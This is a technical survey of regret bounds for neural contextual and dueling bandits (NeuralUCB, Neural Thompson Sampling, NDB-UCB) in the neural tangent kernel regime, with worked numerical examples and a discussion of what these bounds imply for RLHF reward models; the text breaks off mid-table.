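# Regret bounds for neural dueling bandits and neural preference models in the tangent-kernel regime

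## Background on pairwise comparisons, regret and wide networks

In a dueling bandit problem, a system shows a person two options at a time, records which one the person prefers, and tries to find the best options from those choices alone. A chat assistant faces this problem when it asks a user to pick between two answers, as does a search engine that compares two rankings. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* that users tend to give more accurate relative preferences than absolute ratings.

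In *Neural Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024) proved upper bounds on regret when a very wide neural network learns from pairwise comparisons to estimate how good each option is. Their proof combines linear bandit theory with the theory of wide networks whose weights stay close to their initial values.

### Contexts, arms and hidden rewards

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, and a language model drafts five answers. The question is the *context* and each draft is an *arm*. The system represents each question-draft pair as a vector x. It shows the user two of the five drafts and records y = 1 if the user prefers the first and y = 0 otherwise. The next round has a different question and different drafts. This repeated problem is called a *contextual dueling bandit*.

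Behind the choices the theory places a *hidden reward* f(x), a number for how good the draft is as an answer to that question. Nobody observes f. The *Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model* ties it to the votes:

P(x₁ beats x₂) = μ(f(x₁) − f(x₂)), with μ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The S-shaped function μ is the sigmoid, called the *link function* in this role. Two drafts with equal rewards are equally likely to win a vote. A draft whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, rising to 95% for a difference of 3 and 99.3% for a difference of 5. The formula uses only the difference in rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change the vote probabilities, and the absolute level cannot be learned from votes. The model also rules out cycles in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. It assumes that all users have the same reward function unless the context identifies the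 user.

*Regret* measures the reward lost while learning. Suppose the best carpet answer has reward 0.9 and two others have 0.7 and 0.2. *Average regret* is the best reward minus the mean reward of the two answers shown, and *weak regret* is the best reward minus the larger of the two. Showing the 0.9 answer beside the 0.2 answer gives an average regret of 0.35 and a weak regret of 0. Showing 0.7 beside 0.2 gives 0.45 and 0.2. Weak regret never exceeds average regret, so a bound on average regret, which Ben Yahmed and colleagues analyse, also bounds weak regret. Average regret is zero only when the best answer is shown beside an equally good one, typically itself. A vote between two copies of the same answer carries no information, so any learner must incur some average regret to learn anything.

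The cumulative regret is the sum of these losses over T rounds. A learner that chooses at random loses about the same amount every round, so its regret grows in proportion to T. *Sublinear regret* grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round goes to zero. If the regret is 10√T, for example, the average loss per round is 1 after 100 rounds and 0.1 after 10,000. Sublinearity describes only long-run behavior, so it doesn't determine how many votes a system needs before its choices become good.

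### Exploration when the reward is linear

The way to sublinear regret is easiest to see in a simpler problem. Let the reward be linear, f(x) = ⟨x, θ*⟩ for an unknown vector θ*, and let the user return a noisy score for a single arm instead of a vote between two. After t rounds with arms x₁, …, x_t and scores y₁, …, y_t, the learner computes the regularized least-squares estimate

θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ x_s y_s, with V = λI + Σ x_s x_sᵀ.

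The matrix V records the directions the learner has tried. The constant λ > 0 keeps V invertible and shrinks the estimate slightly towards zero.

How far can θ̂ be from θ*? Textbook confidence intervals do not apply, because the learner chose each arm in the light of earlier noise, and several published analyses went wrong on this point. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, settled it with a bound for sums of noise terms that holds however the past influences the choice of arms. With probability at least 1 − δ, in every round at once, θ* lies in the *confidence ellipsoid*

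‖θ̂ − θ*‖_V ≤ β, with β = R √(2 log(√(det V / det λI) / δ)) + √λ S.

Here R is the scale of the noise, S is an upper bound on the length of θ*, and ‖u‖_V stands for √(uᵀVu). The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the learner has tried often and wide in the others. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality turns it into an error bar for any single arm:

|⟨x, θ̂⟩ − ⟨x, θ*⟩| ≤ β ‖x‖_{V⁻¹}, with ‖x‖_{V⁻¹} = √(xᵀV⁻¹x).

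The quantity ‖x‖_{V⁻¹} is the *exploration bonus*. In each round the learner picks the arm that maximizes the estimated reward plus β times the bonus. This sum is the highest reward consistent with the data.

As an example in two dimensions, let arm A be (1, 0) and arm B be (0, 1), with λ = 1, S = 1, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Suppose the learner has shown A 24 times, with an average score of 0.60, and B three times, with an average score of 0.40. Then V is diagonal with entries 25 and 4, θ̂ is (0.576, 0.300), and β is about 1.33.

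| Arm | Times shown | Estimate | Bonus | Estimate + β × bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 24 | 0.576 | 0.200 | 0.84 |
| B = (0, 1) | 3 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.96 |
| C = (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.586 | 0.418 | 1.14 |

Between A and B, the learner picks B, although B's estimate is much lower, because after only three trials B could still be better. If C is also available, the learner picks C. It has never shown C, but because the reward is linear, it can use the trials of A and B to compute an estimate and a finite error bar for any arm between them. This sharing across arms makes learning possible when every question comes with new answers.

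The same bonuses also control the regret. If the ellipsoid contains θ*, the chosen arm's optimistic value is at least the best arm's optimistic value, which is at least the best arm's true reward. The true reward of the chosen arm x is at most 2β‖x‖_{V⁻¹} below its optimistic value, so the regret of the round is also at most 2β‖x‖_{V⁻¹}. The total regret therefore depends on how fast the bonuses shrink.

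They shrink because every arm with a large bonus enlarges V. Showing B once more in the example raises the determinant of V from 100 to 125, a factor of 1.25, which is exactly 1 plus the square of B's bonus. This identity holds in general:

det V_t = det V_{t−1} · (1 + ‖x_t‖²_{V_{t−1}⁻¹}).

Taking logarithms and adding up the rounds, the sum of log(1 + bonus²) equals log(det V_T / det V₀). For any u between 0 and 1, u is at most 2 log(1 + u). As long as no bonus exceeds 1, then, the squared bonuses add up to at most 2 log(det V_T / det V₀). One more use of Cauchy-Schwarz passes from the squares to the bonuses themselves:

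Σ ‖x_t‖_{V_{t−1}⁻¹} ≤ √(2T log(det V_T / det V₀)).

With λ = 1 the starting determinant is 1, and the right-hand side is √(2T log det V_T). If every arm has norm at most 1, each round adds at most 1 to the sum of V's eigenvalues. For a given sum, the determinant is largest when the d eigenvalues are equal, so log det V_T ≤ d log(λ + T/d), which grows slowly with T. In two dimensions the bonuses therefore sum to at most 158 over 1,000 rounds and 2,080 over 100,000. With the constants of the example, the bound on average regret per round falls from about 0.45 to about 0.06.

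These are worst-case figures, and the factor β matters in practice as well as in theory. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues ran a two-dimensional problem with noise of 0.1 for 10,000 rounds and found far lower regret with their confidence ellipsoid than with an older, larger confidence set. For votes between two arms, the difference x₁ − x₂ replaces x and a logistic fit replaces least squares, but the analysis still tracks V and its determinant.

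### From a linear reward to a wide network

A linear function is a poor model of the reward for most answers. For example, advice about carpets improves with length up to a point and then gets worse, which a linear function of length can't represent. So the learner fits a neural network h(x; θ), where θ denotes all the weights. Training starts from random weights θ₀. Each hidden layer has m units, and m is called the *width*.

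Any smooth function looks straight from close by. Near θ₀ the first-order Taylor expansion of the network is

h(x; θ) ≈ h(x; θ₀) + ⟨g(x; θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩,

where g(x; θ₀) is the gradient of the output with respect to every weight, computed before training starts. These gradients are the *tangent features* of x. The right-hand side is a linear model in θ, although it can bend freely as x changes. If the approximation holds throughout training, g(x; θ₀) can stand in for x in the ellipsoid and the bonus, a substitution that Zhou, Li and Gu (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, made for bandits with directly observed rewards. The features then have as many coordinates as the network has weights, often millions, and the bound d log(λ + T/d) becomes useless. The log-determinant itself can stay small if the data vary in only a few directions, and it enters the neural theorems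 as the *effective dimension*.

A linear model's predictions depend on its features only through their inner products. For tangent features, the inner product of g(x; θ₀) and g(x′; θ₀), divided by the width, tends to a fixed function as the width goes to infinity. This limit is the *neural tangent kernel (NTK)*, and it measures how far a training step on x moves the output at x′. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced it and proved two theorems about it at infinite width. The first is that the kernel does not depend on the random draw of the weights, only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights. The second is that the kernel stays constant during training, so the network learns exactly as a method with that fixed kernel would. The proof of the second theorem needs an activation function with a bounded second derivative.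 The bandit theorems use the ReLU, max(z, 0), which does not have one, though Jacot and colleagues thought the condition was unnecessary.

A wide network can fit its data while its weights hardly move because it has so many of them. An example is a network with one hidden layer of width m = 10,000 and output (1/√m) Σ a_j ReLU(b_j · x), where the weights and hidden activations are all of size about 1. Changing a single a_j by one unit changes the output by about 0.01. Moving every a_j by just 0.01 in the direction that improves the fit changes the output by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, which is enough to fit a reward of ordinary size. If the incoming weights b_j move by a similar amount, each activation shifts by about 0.01, so the gradients change by about 1% and the Taylor expansion is off by about 0.01. At width 100, each weight would move by 0.1 and the error would be about 0.1. Both the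 relative movement of the weights and the error shrink like 1/√m.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved this rate for deep networks trained with squared loss and a small enough learning rate. The relative movement of the weights, the change in the kernel and the *linearization error* (the gap between the trained network and its linearized copy) are all of order 1/√m, however long training lasts. They also measured these quantities in ReLU networks with three hidden layers, after 131,072 steps on 128 images of handwritten digits. The weights in the first and last layers followed the 1/√m rate, those in the middle layers moved even less, and the change in the kernel shrank at a rate closer to 1/m. The linearization error grew with the number of training examples, so larger training sets need wider networks to keep it small.

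One of their findings is directly relevant to preference learning, which trains on votes with a cross-entropy loss (the negative log-probability of the observed choice). Under that loss, some outputs keep growing as long as training continues, and if the network and its linearization have already diverged, the gap between them grows much larger.

### Lazy training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named the phenomenon *lazy training* and traced it to scale. Multiply the output of almost any model by a large factor α, arrange for the output to start at zero, and the weights need to move only a distance of order 1/α to fit the same targets. Over a movement that short the model is nearly linear. For squared loss they gave a test: training is lazy when

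(distance from the starting output to the target) × (curvature of the model) / (slope of the model)²

is much smaller than 1. Width produces laziness only through the scale that comes with it. A network with one hidden layer and a factor of 1/√m in front becomes lazy as m grows. With 1/m in front, the same network keeps moving its weights by a substantial amount at any width. "The network is wide" is therefore not enough by itself to put a model in the regime of the theorems.

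Their experiments raise a further doubt. They trained two widened convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, first normally and then with α = 10⁷, which forces the networks to be lazy. Normal training reached 89.7% and 91.0% accuracy on test images, and lazy training reached 61.7% and 56.7%. Part of this gap comes from poor optimization, since the lazy networks classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of their training images correctly, and a linearized network with a specially designed architecture had reached 77.4% elsewhere. But methods with untrained, fixed features scored 82% to 84% on the same task, so the tangent features of these standard networks were not a particularly good choice even among fixed features.

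Lee and colleagues, by contrast, reported that a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on all of CIFAR-10, stayed close to its linearization. The two results are compatible, because a wide enough network with a suitable scale and learning rate behaves linearly. Chizat and colleagues accept this but argue that the networks that perform well in practice are far from that limit, because their features change during training. Both sets of experiments used image classifiers from before 2020, so they don't establish whether a reward model would stay close to its linearization.

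### What a small norm means

The neural theorems also require the hidden reward to be simple, in a sense that depends on the kernel. Every kernel has an associated space of functions, its *reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS)*, with a norm. The norm of a function is the length of the shortest weight vector that produces it from the kernel's features. For the NTK, a function has a small norm if the linearized network can produce it by moving its parameters a short distance from θ₀.

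Suppose two drafts differ by one word, so that one recommends bleach on wool and the other warns against it, and their kernel value is 0.9 on a scale where identical inputs score 1. The kernel matrix H has ones on the diagonal and 0.9 off it. For a vector h of true rewards, the smallest norm that fits them is √(hᵀH⁻¹h). This is about 1.03 if both drafts have a reward of 1, and about 4.47 if one has a reward of 1 and the other −1. The network's weights have to move more than four times as far in the second case, because almost any change that raises one output also raises the other. A small norm therefore means that inputs that are similar under the kernel have similar rewards.

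Zhou and colleagues proved that if the network is wide enough, some weight vector θ* makes the linearized network match the true reward at every context, with √m ‖θ* − θ₀‖ at most √(2hᵀH⁻¹h). The *norm bound* B is an upper bound on √(2hᵀH⁻¹h), and it appears in the regret bound of Verma and colleagues. As long as H is invertible, every finite list of rewards has some finite B, so assuming a norm bound restricts the rewards only through the size of B, which nobody can compute without knowing the rewards.

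### The claim about reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is widely used to make language models follow people's preferences. Developers collect votes between pairs of answers, fit a reward model to them, usually with the BTL formula, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The reward model corresponds to h(x; θ), and errors in its estimate of the difference between two answers carry over into the language model's training.

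Verma and colleagues bound that error, the gap between true and estimated reward differences, and call the result "a theoretical guarantee on the quality of the learned reward model" in RLHF. The proof assumes that the network starts from random weights, stays close to them during training, and is wide enough for its linearization to be accurate. It also assumes that the reward has moderate norm. Developers usually build a large reward model from a pretrained language model and train it in whatever way gives the best predictions. Whether the guarantee is informative for such a model depends on whether its training is lazy and on how large the effective dimension, the norm bound and the required width are in practice.

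## Confidence bounds built from network gradients

The linear learner scores each arm by an estimate plus a multiple of a bonus, and a neural learner uses the same two quantities. The network's output serves as the estimate, but it comes without an error bar, so neural bandit algorithms compute one from the network's gradients and use it as the bonus. Past data constrain the weights more tightly in some directions than in others. If the gradient at a new draft points mostly in poorly constrained directions, the output for that draft could easily be wrong.

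The first algorithms of this kind receive numerical rewards, such as a user's rating of one draft from 0 to 1. The version for votes between two drafts replaces the single gradient with the difference between the two drafts' gradients.

### NeuralUCB

Zhou and colleagues named their algorithm NeuralUCB after its upper confidence bound (UCB), which is the estimate plus the scaled bonus. In each of T rounds, the learner sees K arms, chooses one and observes its reward plus noise of scale R.

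A network with random weights starts with random outputs, and the linearization at θ₀ would include these offsets. Zhou and colleagues remove them by building the network from two halves whose initial outputs cancel. They replace the input x with (x, x)/√2, which has the same norm, and feed one copy to each half. Every weight matrix before the last contains the same random block twice, once for each half, with zeros connecting the halves. The last layer has weights w for the first half and −w for the second, so the network's initial output is exactly zero for every input x.

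The gradient does not cancel, because changing one last-layer weight changes the output in proportion to the activation of the unit it multiplies, regardless of what the other half contributes. Near θ₀ the network is therefore approximately the linear model ⟨g(x; θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩, with no offset, and training can change the two halves so that their outputs no longer cancel.

The learner keeps a matrix V with one row and one column per weight. It starts at λI, and each round adds the outer product of the chosen arm's gradient with itself:

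V_t = V_{t−1} + g(x_t; θ_{t−1}) g(x_t; θ_{t−1})ᵀ / m.

The bonus of an arm x is

√(g(x; θ_{t−1})ᵀ V_{t−1}⁻¹ g(x; θ_{t−1}) / m),

and the learner picks the arm with the largest h(x; θ_{t−1}) + β × bonus. The multiplier β is the one from the linear case, with the norm bound B in place of S, plus corrections for finite width and unfinished training.

After observing the reward, the learner retrains the network on all the data so far. It takes J steps of gradient descent on

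½ Σ (h(x_s; θ) − y_s)² + ½ mλ ‖θ − θ₀‖².

The second term is the *proximity penalty*. The weights move a distance of order 1/√m, so the factor m keeps the penalty the same size at any width. Every retraining starts from θ₀, not from the previous round's weights.

NeuralUCB computes its gradients at the current weights, although the theory treats them as fixed at θ₀. Zhou and colleagues also tested NeuralUCB₀, which does fix the gradients at θ₀ and fits a linear model to the tangent features. The two should behave almost identically in a very wide network, but NeuralUCB had lower regret in experiments with networks of width 20 and 100. These networks probably learned useful features during training, which a purely linear account leaves out, so their good results are not evidence that the linear account describes them. The experiments do support the bonus, because the same network with random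 exploration in a fixed share of rounds did worse than NeuralUCB, though better than a linear learner. Zhou and colleagues replaced β in these runs with a constant tuned for each problem.

### The theorem and its proof

Let H be the NTK matrix of all TK contexts and let d̃ = log det(I + H/λ) be the effective dimension. (Zhou and colleagues divide this by log(1 + TK/λ).) If the network is wide enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the regret of NeuralUCB is at most

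3 √(T(d̃ + 2)) × [R √(d̃ + 2 + 2 log(1/δ)) + 2√λ B + training error] + 1.

This bound is of order d̃√T when B is moderate. With R = 0.1, λ = 1, B = 1, δ = 0.05 and d̃ = 50, and ignoring the training error, the bound over 10,000 rounds is about 6,000, or 0.6 per round, for rewards between 0 and 1. The training error shrinks exponentially with J, but making it negligible takes on the order of TL/λ steps times a logarithmic factor, where L is the depth. For two layers and 10,000 rounds, TL/λ alone is 20,000 steps per retraining.

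The proof begins with the weight vector θ* for which the linearized network matches every true reward. It exists because there are only TK contexts, far fewer than the p weights of a wide network. Stack the scaled tangent features g(x; θ₀)/√m as the columns of a matrix G with p rows. Weights that reproduce every true reward solve TK linear equations in p unknowns, and the shortest solution is

√m (θ* − θ₀) = G(GᵀG)⁻¹h.

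Its squared length is hᵀ(GᵀG)⁻¹h. In a wide network, GᵀG is so close to H that this is at most 2hᵀH⁻¹h, which explains the factor 2 in the norm bound. The matrix H has to be invertible, so strictly speaking no context may appear twice. The vector θ* is used only in the proof. It reproduces the rewards on these TK contexts but need not do so on others.

To link the trained network to a linear regression, Zhou and colleagues compare gradient descent on the network with an imaginary run of gradient descent on its linearization, using the same starting point and step size. The imaginary run converges to the *ridge estimate*, the regularized least-squares fit with tangent features in place of x. The weights in both runs move a distance of order m^(−1/2), and the gap between the runs is of order m^(−2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Relative to the distance moved, the gap shrinks slowly, like m^(−1/6),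 which is 0.46 at width 100 and still 0.1 at width one million, before including large factors in T and L.

The confidence ellipsoid for linear bandits applies to the ridge estimate, and it extends to the trained weights because the gap between the two is small. The rest of the proof follows the linear case and gives a bound in terms of log(det V_T / det λI), plus a linearization error in each round. The final "+1" in the theorem accounts for these errors, and the width condition is there mainly to keep them small enough for this.

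### How the log-determinant replaces the number of weights

One more step is necessary. V has p rows, so the linear bound on its log-determinant would give a regret bound of order p√T. With rewards between 0 and 1, regret over T rounds cannot exceed T, so this bound is uninformative until T exceeds p². That takes about 176,000 rounds for the smallest network that Zhou and colleagues used, which had 420 weights, and 10¹⁸ rounds for a network with a billion weights.

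The way out is an identity for determinants. For any matrix G,

det(I + GGᵀ/λ) = det(I + GᵀG/λ).

The p × p matrix on the left contains sums over weights that cannot be usefully bounded. The TK × TK matrix on the right contains only the inner products between contexts, which are close to the entries of H. Adding the arms that the learner did not choose can only increase the determinant, so log(det V_T / det λI) is at most log det(I + H/λ) plus a small error.

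The two drafts about bleach on wool have a kernel value of 0.9 between them. With λ = 1, the matrix I + H has 2 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it, so its determinant is 3.19, and the logarithm of the determinant is 1.16. The result is the same whether each gradient has 420 coordinates or a billion. Two unrelated drafts, with a kernel value of 0, would give 1.39, and two drafts that are identical under the kernel, with a value of 1, would give 1.10.

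The regret bound now depends on the number of contexts instead of the number of weights, and d̃ may grow as contexts accumulate.

### Neural Thompson Sampling

In Thompson sampling, the learner randomly draws a plausible reward for each arm and picks the arm with the highest draw. Arms with wide error bars sometimes get high draws, so the learner occasionally explores them.

*Neural Thompson Sampling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the same network and the same kind of matrix as NeuralUCB. For each arm, the learner draws one number from a normal distribution whose mean is the network's output and whose standard deviation is νσ, where σ is √λ times the NeuralUCB bonus. This takes only K random numbers per round, whereas earlier neural versions of Thompson sampling often drew random network weights, a vector with p entries.

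The scale ν has almost the same formula as β because the proof needs the sampling distribution to be about as wide as the confidence bound. With high probability, the network's output is within νσ of the true reward, apart from a linearization error. If the network underestimates the best arm by the full νσ, a draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation νσ still exceeds that arm's true reward about 16% of the time. The proof uses a cruder lower bound of 1/(4e√π), about 5%. If the distribution were ten times narrower, the draw would have to land ten standard deviations above its mean, which practically never happens, and the learner could ignore the best arm indefinitely. A much wider distribution would keep the learner optimistic but make it choose poor arms too often.

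Zhang and colleagues then call an arm *saturated* if its shortfall in reward is large compared with its own error bar. Choosing any other arm adds little more than a multiple of its σ to the regret. Because the best arm's sampled value is high enough at least 5% of the time, the learner chooses an unsaturated arm with at least about that probability, and each such choice shrinks the error bars. The regret is again of order d̃√T up to logarithmic factors, though with larger constants than for NeuralUCB.

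Random draws have a practical advantage when feedback arrives late. Zhang and colleagues released rewards to both algorithms in batches of varying size and found that NeuralUCB's regret rose faster as the delay grew. They suggest that the random draws sustain exploration between updates, while the upper confidence bounds stay fixed.

### The cost of the gradient matrix

Both algorithms store a p × p matrix and need its inverse to compute every bonus. At four bytes per entry, the memory comes to the following:

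| Network | Weights p | Full matrix | Diagonal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 20, 20 inputs | 420 | 0.7 MB | 1.7 kB |
| Width 64, 50 inputs | 7,460 | 223 MB | 30 kB |
| Width 100, 7,840 inputs | 784,100 | 2.5 TB | 3.1 MB |
| Billion-parameter network | 1,000,000,000 | 4,000,000 TB | 4 GB |

The first and third rows match networks that Zhou and colleagues trained on synthetic data and handwritten digits, respectively. The second matches an experiment in *Learning Neural Contextual Bandits Through Perturbed Rewards* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). Time is as much of a problem as memory. Even when the inverse is updated rather than recomputed, the update takes on the order of p² operations each round, and so does computing each arm's bonus.

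The usual remedy is to keep only the diagonal of V. Zhou and colleagues did this at width 100, as did Zhang and colleagues. The regret theorems do not cover this version, and a two-dimensional example shows how it can fail. Let λ = 1, and suppose the learner has shown an arm with features (1, 1)/√2 a hundred times. The full matrix gives this arm a bonus of 0.10. It gives a bonus of 1 to an arm with features (1, −1)/√2, which is orthogonal to the first, so the data contain no information about it. Both diagonal entries of V are 51, so the diagonal alone gives both arms a bonus of 0.14, which greatly understates the uncertainty about the second arm.

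The effect of using only the matrix's diagonal depends on how strongly the gradient's coordinates are correlated, and Jia and colleagues point out that nobody can determine this in advance. They ran both the diagonal and full-matrix versions with the 7,460-weight network. On synthetic rewards, the diagonal version had clearly higher regret. In classification, the full matrix did much better on a mushroom dataset but made little difference on a dataset of space-shuttle readings.

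The learner can also compute the bonus exactly without the p × p matrix. The same algebra that shrinks the determinant lets it use the t × t matrix of inner products between the gradients of the t arms it has shown. After 10,000 rounds that matrix takes 400 MB at any p, but the learner still has to store or recompute the gradients, and 10,000 gradients of a billion-parameter network take 40 TB. The matrix also grows every round, and Zhou and colleagues stopped adding data to a kernel-based competitor of this type after 1,000 rounds.

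### Exploring from the last layer

One way to use less memory is to treat the last hidden layer as a fixed set of features and run a linear bandit on top. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2020) call this *shallow exploration* in *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, and name their algorithm Neural-LinUCB. If the last hidden layer has d units, the matrix in the confidence bound is d × d. With 4,096 units it takes 67 MB, regardless of how many weights the earlier layers have.

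Xu and colleagues ran networks of width 2,000 for 15,000 rounds on three classification datasets. On the shuttle data, Neural-LinUCB took 783 seconds and NeuralUCB with a diagonal matrix took 19,028. Neural-LinUCB was about 2.6 and 3.5 times faster on the other two datasets, and had lower regret on all three. Because the full matrix was impractical at that width, the comparison shows only that last-layer features beat a crude approximation to the full-gradient method.

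The price appears in the theorem. The regret bound has a first part of order d√T, as for a linear bandit in d dimensions, and a second part proportional to

T × m^(−1/6) × ‖r − r̃‖_{H⁻¹},

where r lists the true rewards and r̃ the outputs of the network as training proceeds. The second part grows linearly with T at any fixed width. If the last factor stays bounded, a width of T³ brings the second part down to order √T, which for 15,000 rounds means more than three trillion units per layer. At the width of 2,000 in the experiments, m^(−1/6) is 0.28, so the theorem does not explain the low regret. NeuralUCB has errors of the same kind, but its theorem hides them in the width condition. The bounded last factor is a further assumption, and an awkward one, because it concerns how well the trained network turns out to fit.

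In *Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems*, Zhu and Benjamin Van Roy (2023) argued that even the last-layer matrix is often intractable in real systems, and reported that industry had hardly adopted Neural Thompson Sampling because it requires so much computation. They instead used an *epinet*, a small additional network that takes the main network's features and a random index as input. Different index values produce different plausible predictions, so drawing an index at random implements Thompson sampling without any matrix. On two recommendation tasks, this raised click-through rates by at least 9% and user ratings by at least 6% over other neural bandits. The support for the method is empirical, and they expected full-scale NeuralUCB and Neural Thompson Sampling to perform about as well, but with orders of magnitude more computation.

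### Adding noise to past rewards

Jia and colleagues removed the matrix from the algorithm. Before each retraining, they add fresh random noise to every observed reward. The learner then picks the arm with the highest output. The only extra computation is generating the noise, and choosing an arm requires no gradients.

This works because retraining converts the noise into an error bar of roughly the right shape. In ridge regression, consider a direction in which V has the value v. Noise of standard deviation s in the past rewards shifts the prediction in that direction by a random amount with standard deviation

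s × bonus × √(1 − λ/v).

In the earlier example with λ = 1, the learner had shown arm A 24 times and arm B three times, so v was 25 for A and 4 for B. The last factor is then 0.98 for A and 0.87 for B, and the random shift is nearly proportional to the bonus. But in a direction the learner has never tried, v equals λ and the factor is zero. The learner has no past rewards to perturb there, so it doesn't explore where the bonus is largest. To rule this out, Jia and colleagues assume a fixed set of K arms, try each one once at the start, and scale up the noise to compensate for the smallest remaining factor.

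The regret bound is again of order d̃√T, but with a much larger constant. For 50 arms and 10,000 rounds, the leading factor is more than 1,600, compared with 3 for NeuralUCB, so the bound is informative only for very long runs. On synthetic rewards, the method performed far better than the bound guarantees. It had about the same regret as NeuralUCB and Neural Thompson Sampling with full matrices, and chose arms much faster. The remaining bottleneck was retraining on the whole history in every round.

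Redrawing all the noise each round also requires about T²/2 random numbers over T rounds. *Ensemble sampling* avoids this by training several networks. Each network adds its own noise to each new reward once and keeps it, and in every round the learner follows one network chosen at random. Sun, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, proved the first high-probability regret bound for a neural version, Neural-ES, of order d̃^(3/2)√T. They trace the additional factor of √d̃ to the stored noise, which is harder to control than fresh noise, and leave open whether a better proof could remove it. The theorem also requires an ensemble of order K log T, which is about 460 networks for 50 arms and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, though ten networks were enough for competitive regret in their experiments.

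| Method | Extra storage for exploration | Regret bound, up to logarithms | Arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralUCB | p × p matrix | d̃√T | new each round |
| Neural Thompson Sampling | p × p matrix | d̃√T | new each round |
| Neural-LinUCB | d × d matrix | d√T + error of order T·m^(−1/6) | new each round |
| Perturbed rewards | none | d̃√T | fixed set of K |
| Neural-ES | about K log T networks | d̃^(3/2)√T | fixed set of K |

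As the last column shows, the two noise-based theorems require a fixed set of arms. With such a set, Sun and colleagues can bound d̃ by a quantity that does not grow with T, whereas with changing arms d̃ may keep growing. But a learner facing K fixed arms could ignore their features, estimate each arm's average separately, and achieve regret of order √(KT). Leaving logarithms aside, the bound for perturbed rewards improves on this only if d̃ is below √K, and the bound for Neural-ES only if d̃ is below the cube root of K. For 50 arms, these thresholds are about 7 and 3.7. Neither theorem applies to a chat assistant that drafts new answers to every question, because it has no fixed set of arms.

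## Neural dueling bandits and their regret theorem

NeuralUCB needs a numerical reward for every arm it shows. A vote between two arms gives only one bit of information, so Verma and colleagues changed the training loss, the exploration bonus and the rule for choosing arms. The two resulting algorithms are NDB-UCB (neural dueling bandits with an upper confidence bound) and NDB-TS, which uses Thompson sampling.

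### Training on votes

The network still takes one question-draft pair x and outputs one number h(x; θ), and its mirrored halves still make every output zero at θ₀. Before each round, the learner minimizes

L(θ) = −(1/m) Σ log μ(±[h(x_{s,1}; θ) − h(x_{s,2}; θ)]) + ½ λ ‖θ − θ₀‖².

The sum runs over the past rounds s, with a plus sign if the user preferred the first draft and a minus sign otherwise. The first term is the cross-entropy loss and the second is the proximity penalty. Multiplying the whole expression by m gives the penalty the same factor mλ as in NeuralUCB. Without the factor 1/m, a vote between two drafts with equal outputs adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the cross-entropy loss. If the outputs differ by 3, a vote for the draft with the higher output adds 0.05 and a vote for the other adds 3.05.

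Like the BTL model, the loss depends only on differences between the network's outputs for drafts answering the same question. Adding 5 to the output for every draft about carpets and subtracting 2 from the output for every draft about tax returns leaves every term of the cross-entropy unchanged. Votes can therefore reveal which carpet answer is best and by how much, but not whether it is better than the best tax answer. The penalty selects one of the equivalent functions, but that choice isn't based on any information about the users. Regret is unaffected because it also compares drafts within a question.

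The missing reward level does matter when a system must meet an absolute standard. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, studied learners that must always perform almost as well as a trusted baseline. For numerical rewards, an existing safety test adds up lower bounds on the rewards of the arms shown so far. With votes, these bounds can stay loose however much data arrives. Deb and colleagues proved that using the old test unchanged can cause regret linear in T, even if the learner knows the baseline's rewards exactly. They replaced rewards with each arm's probability of beating the best available arm, which depends only on differences in reward.

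### Choosing the two arms

The bonus measures uncertainty about a difference, so it uses the difference between two gradients. Write Δg_s for g(x_{s,1}; θ₀) − g(x_{s,2}; θ₀), the gradient difference of the pair shown in round s. The learner keeps the matrix

V = (λ/κ_μ) I + (1/m) Σ Δg_s Δg_sᵀ,

and the bonus for a pair x, x′ is

σ(x, x′) = √(λ/κ_μ) · ‖(g(x; θ₀) − g(x′; θ₀))/√m‖_{V⁻¹}.

The *slope constant* κ_μ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the possible reward differences. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, their differences lie between −2 and 2, and κ_μ is about 0.105.

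Both algorithms choose the first arm greedily, as the draft x₁ with the highest output. NDB-UCB then chooses as its second arm the draft that maximizes

h(x; θ) + ν σ(x, x₁).

The bonus favors drafts whose difference from x₁ is still uncertain. NDB-TS instead samples a number for each draft from a normal distribution with mean h(x; θ) − h(x₁; θ) and standard deviation ν σ(x, x₁), and picks the draft with the highest number.

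Some earlier algorithms for linear rewards search for the most informative pair of arms, which can mean comparing all K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Fixing the first arm leaves only K − 1 bonuses to compute, so 50 drafts require 49 bonuses instead of 1,225.

The theory sets the multiplier to

ν = (β + B√(λ/κ_μ) + 1) √(κ_μ/λ), with β = (1/κ_μ) √(d̃ + 2 log(1/δ)).

The effective dimension d̃ is the log-determinant of I + (κ_μ/λ)H′, where H′ is the sum of the outer products of the scaled gradient differences over all pairs of drafts in all T rounds. A learner cannot compute this ν, because d̃ depends on drafts the learner has not seen yet and B depends on the true rewards.

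### One round with made-up numbers

Suppose three drafts A, B and C have only two scaled tangent features each, λ/κ_μ is 2, and past votes have made V diagonal with entries 20 and 4. All the numbers in this example are invented. With ν = 1, the learner computes the following:

| Draft | Features | Output h | σ(x, A) | h + σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.7, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
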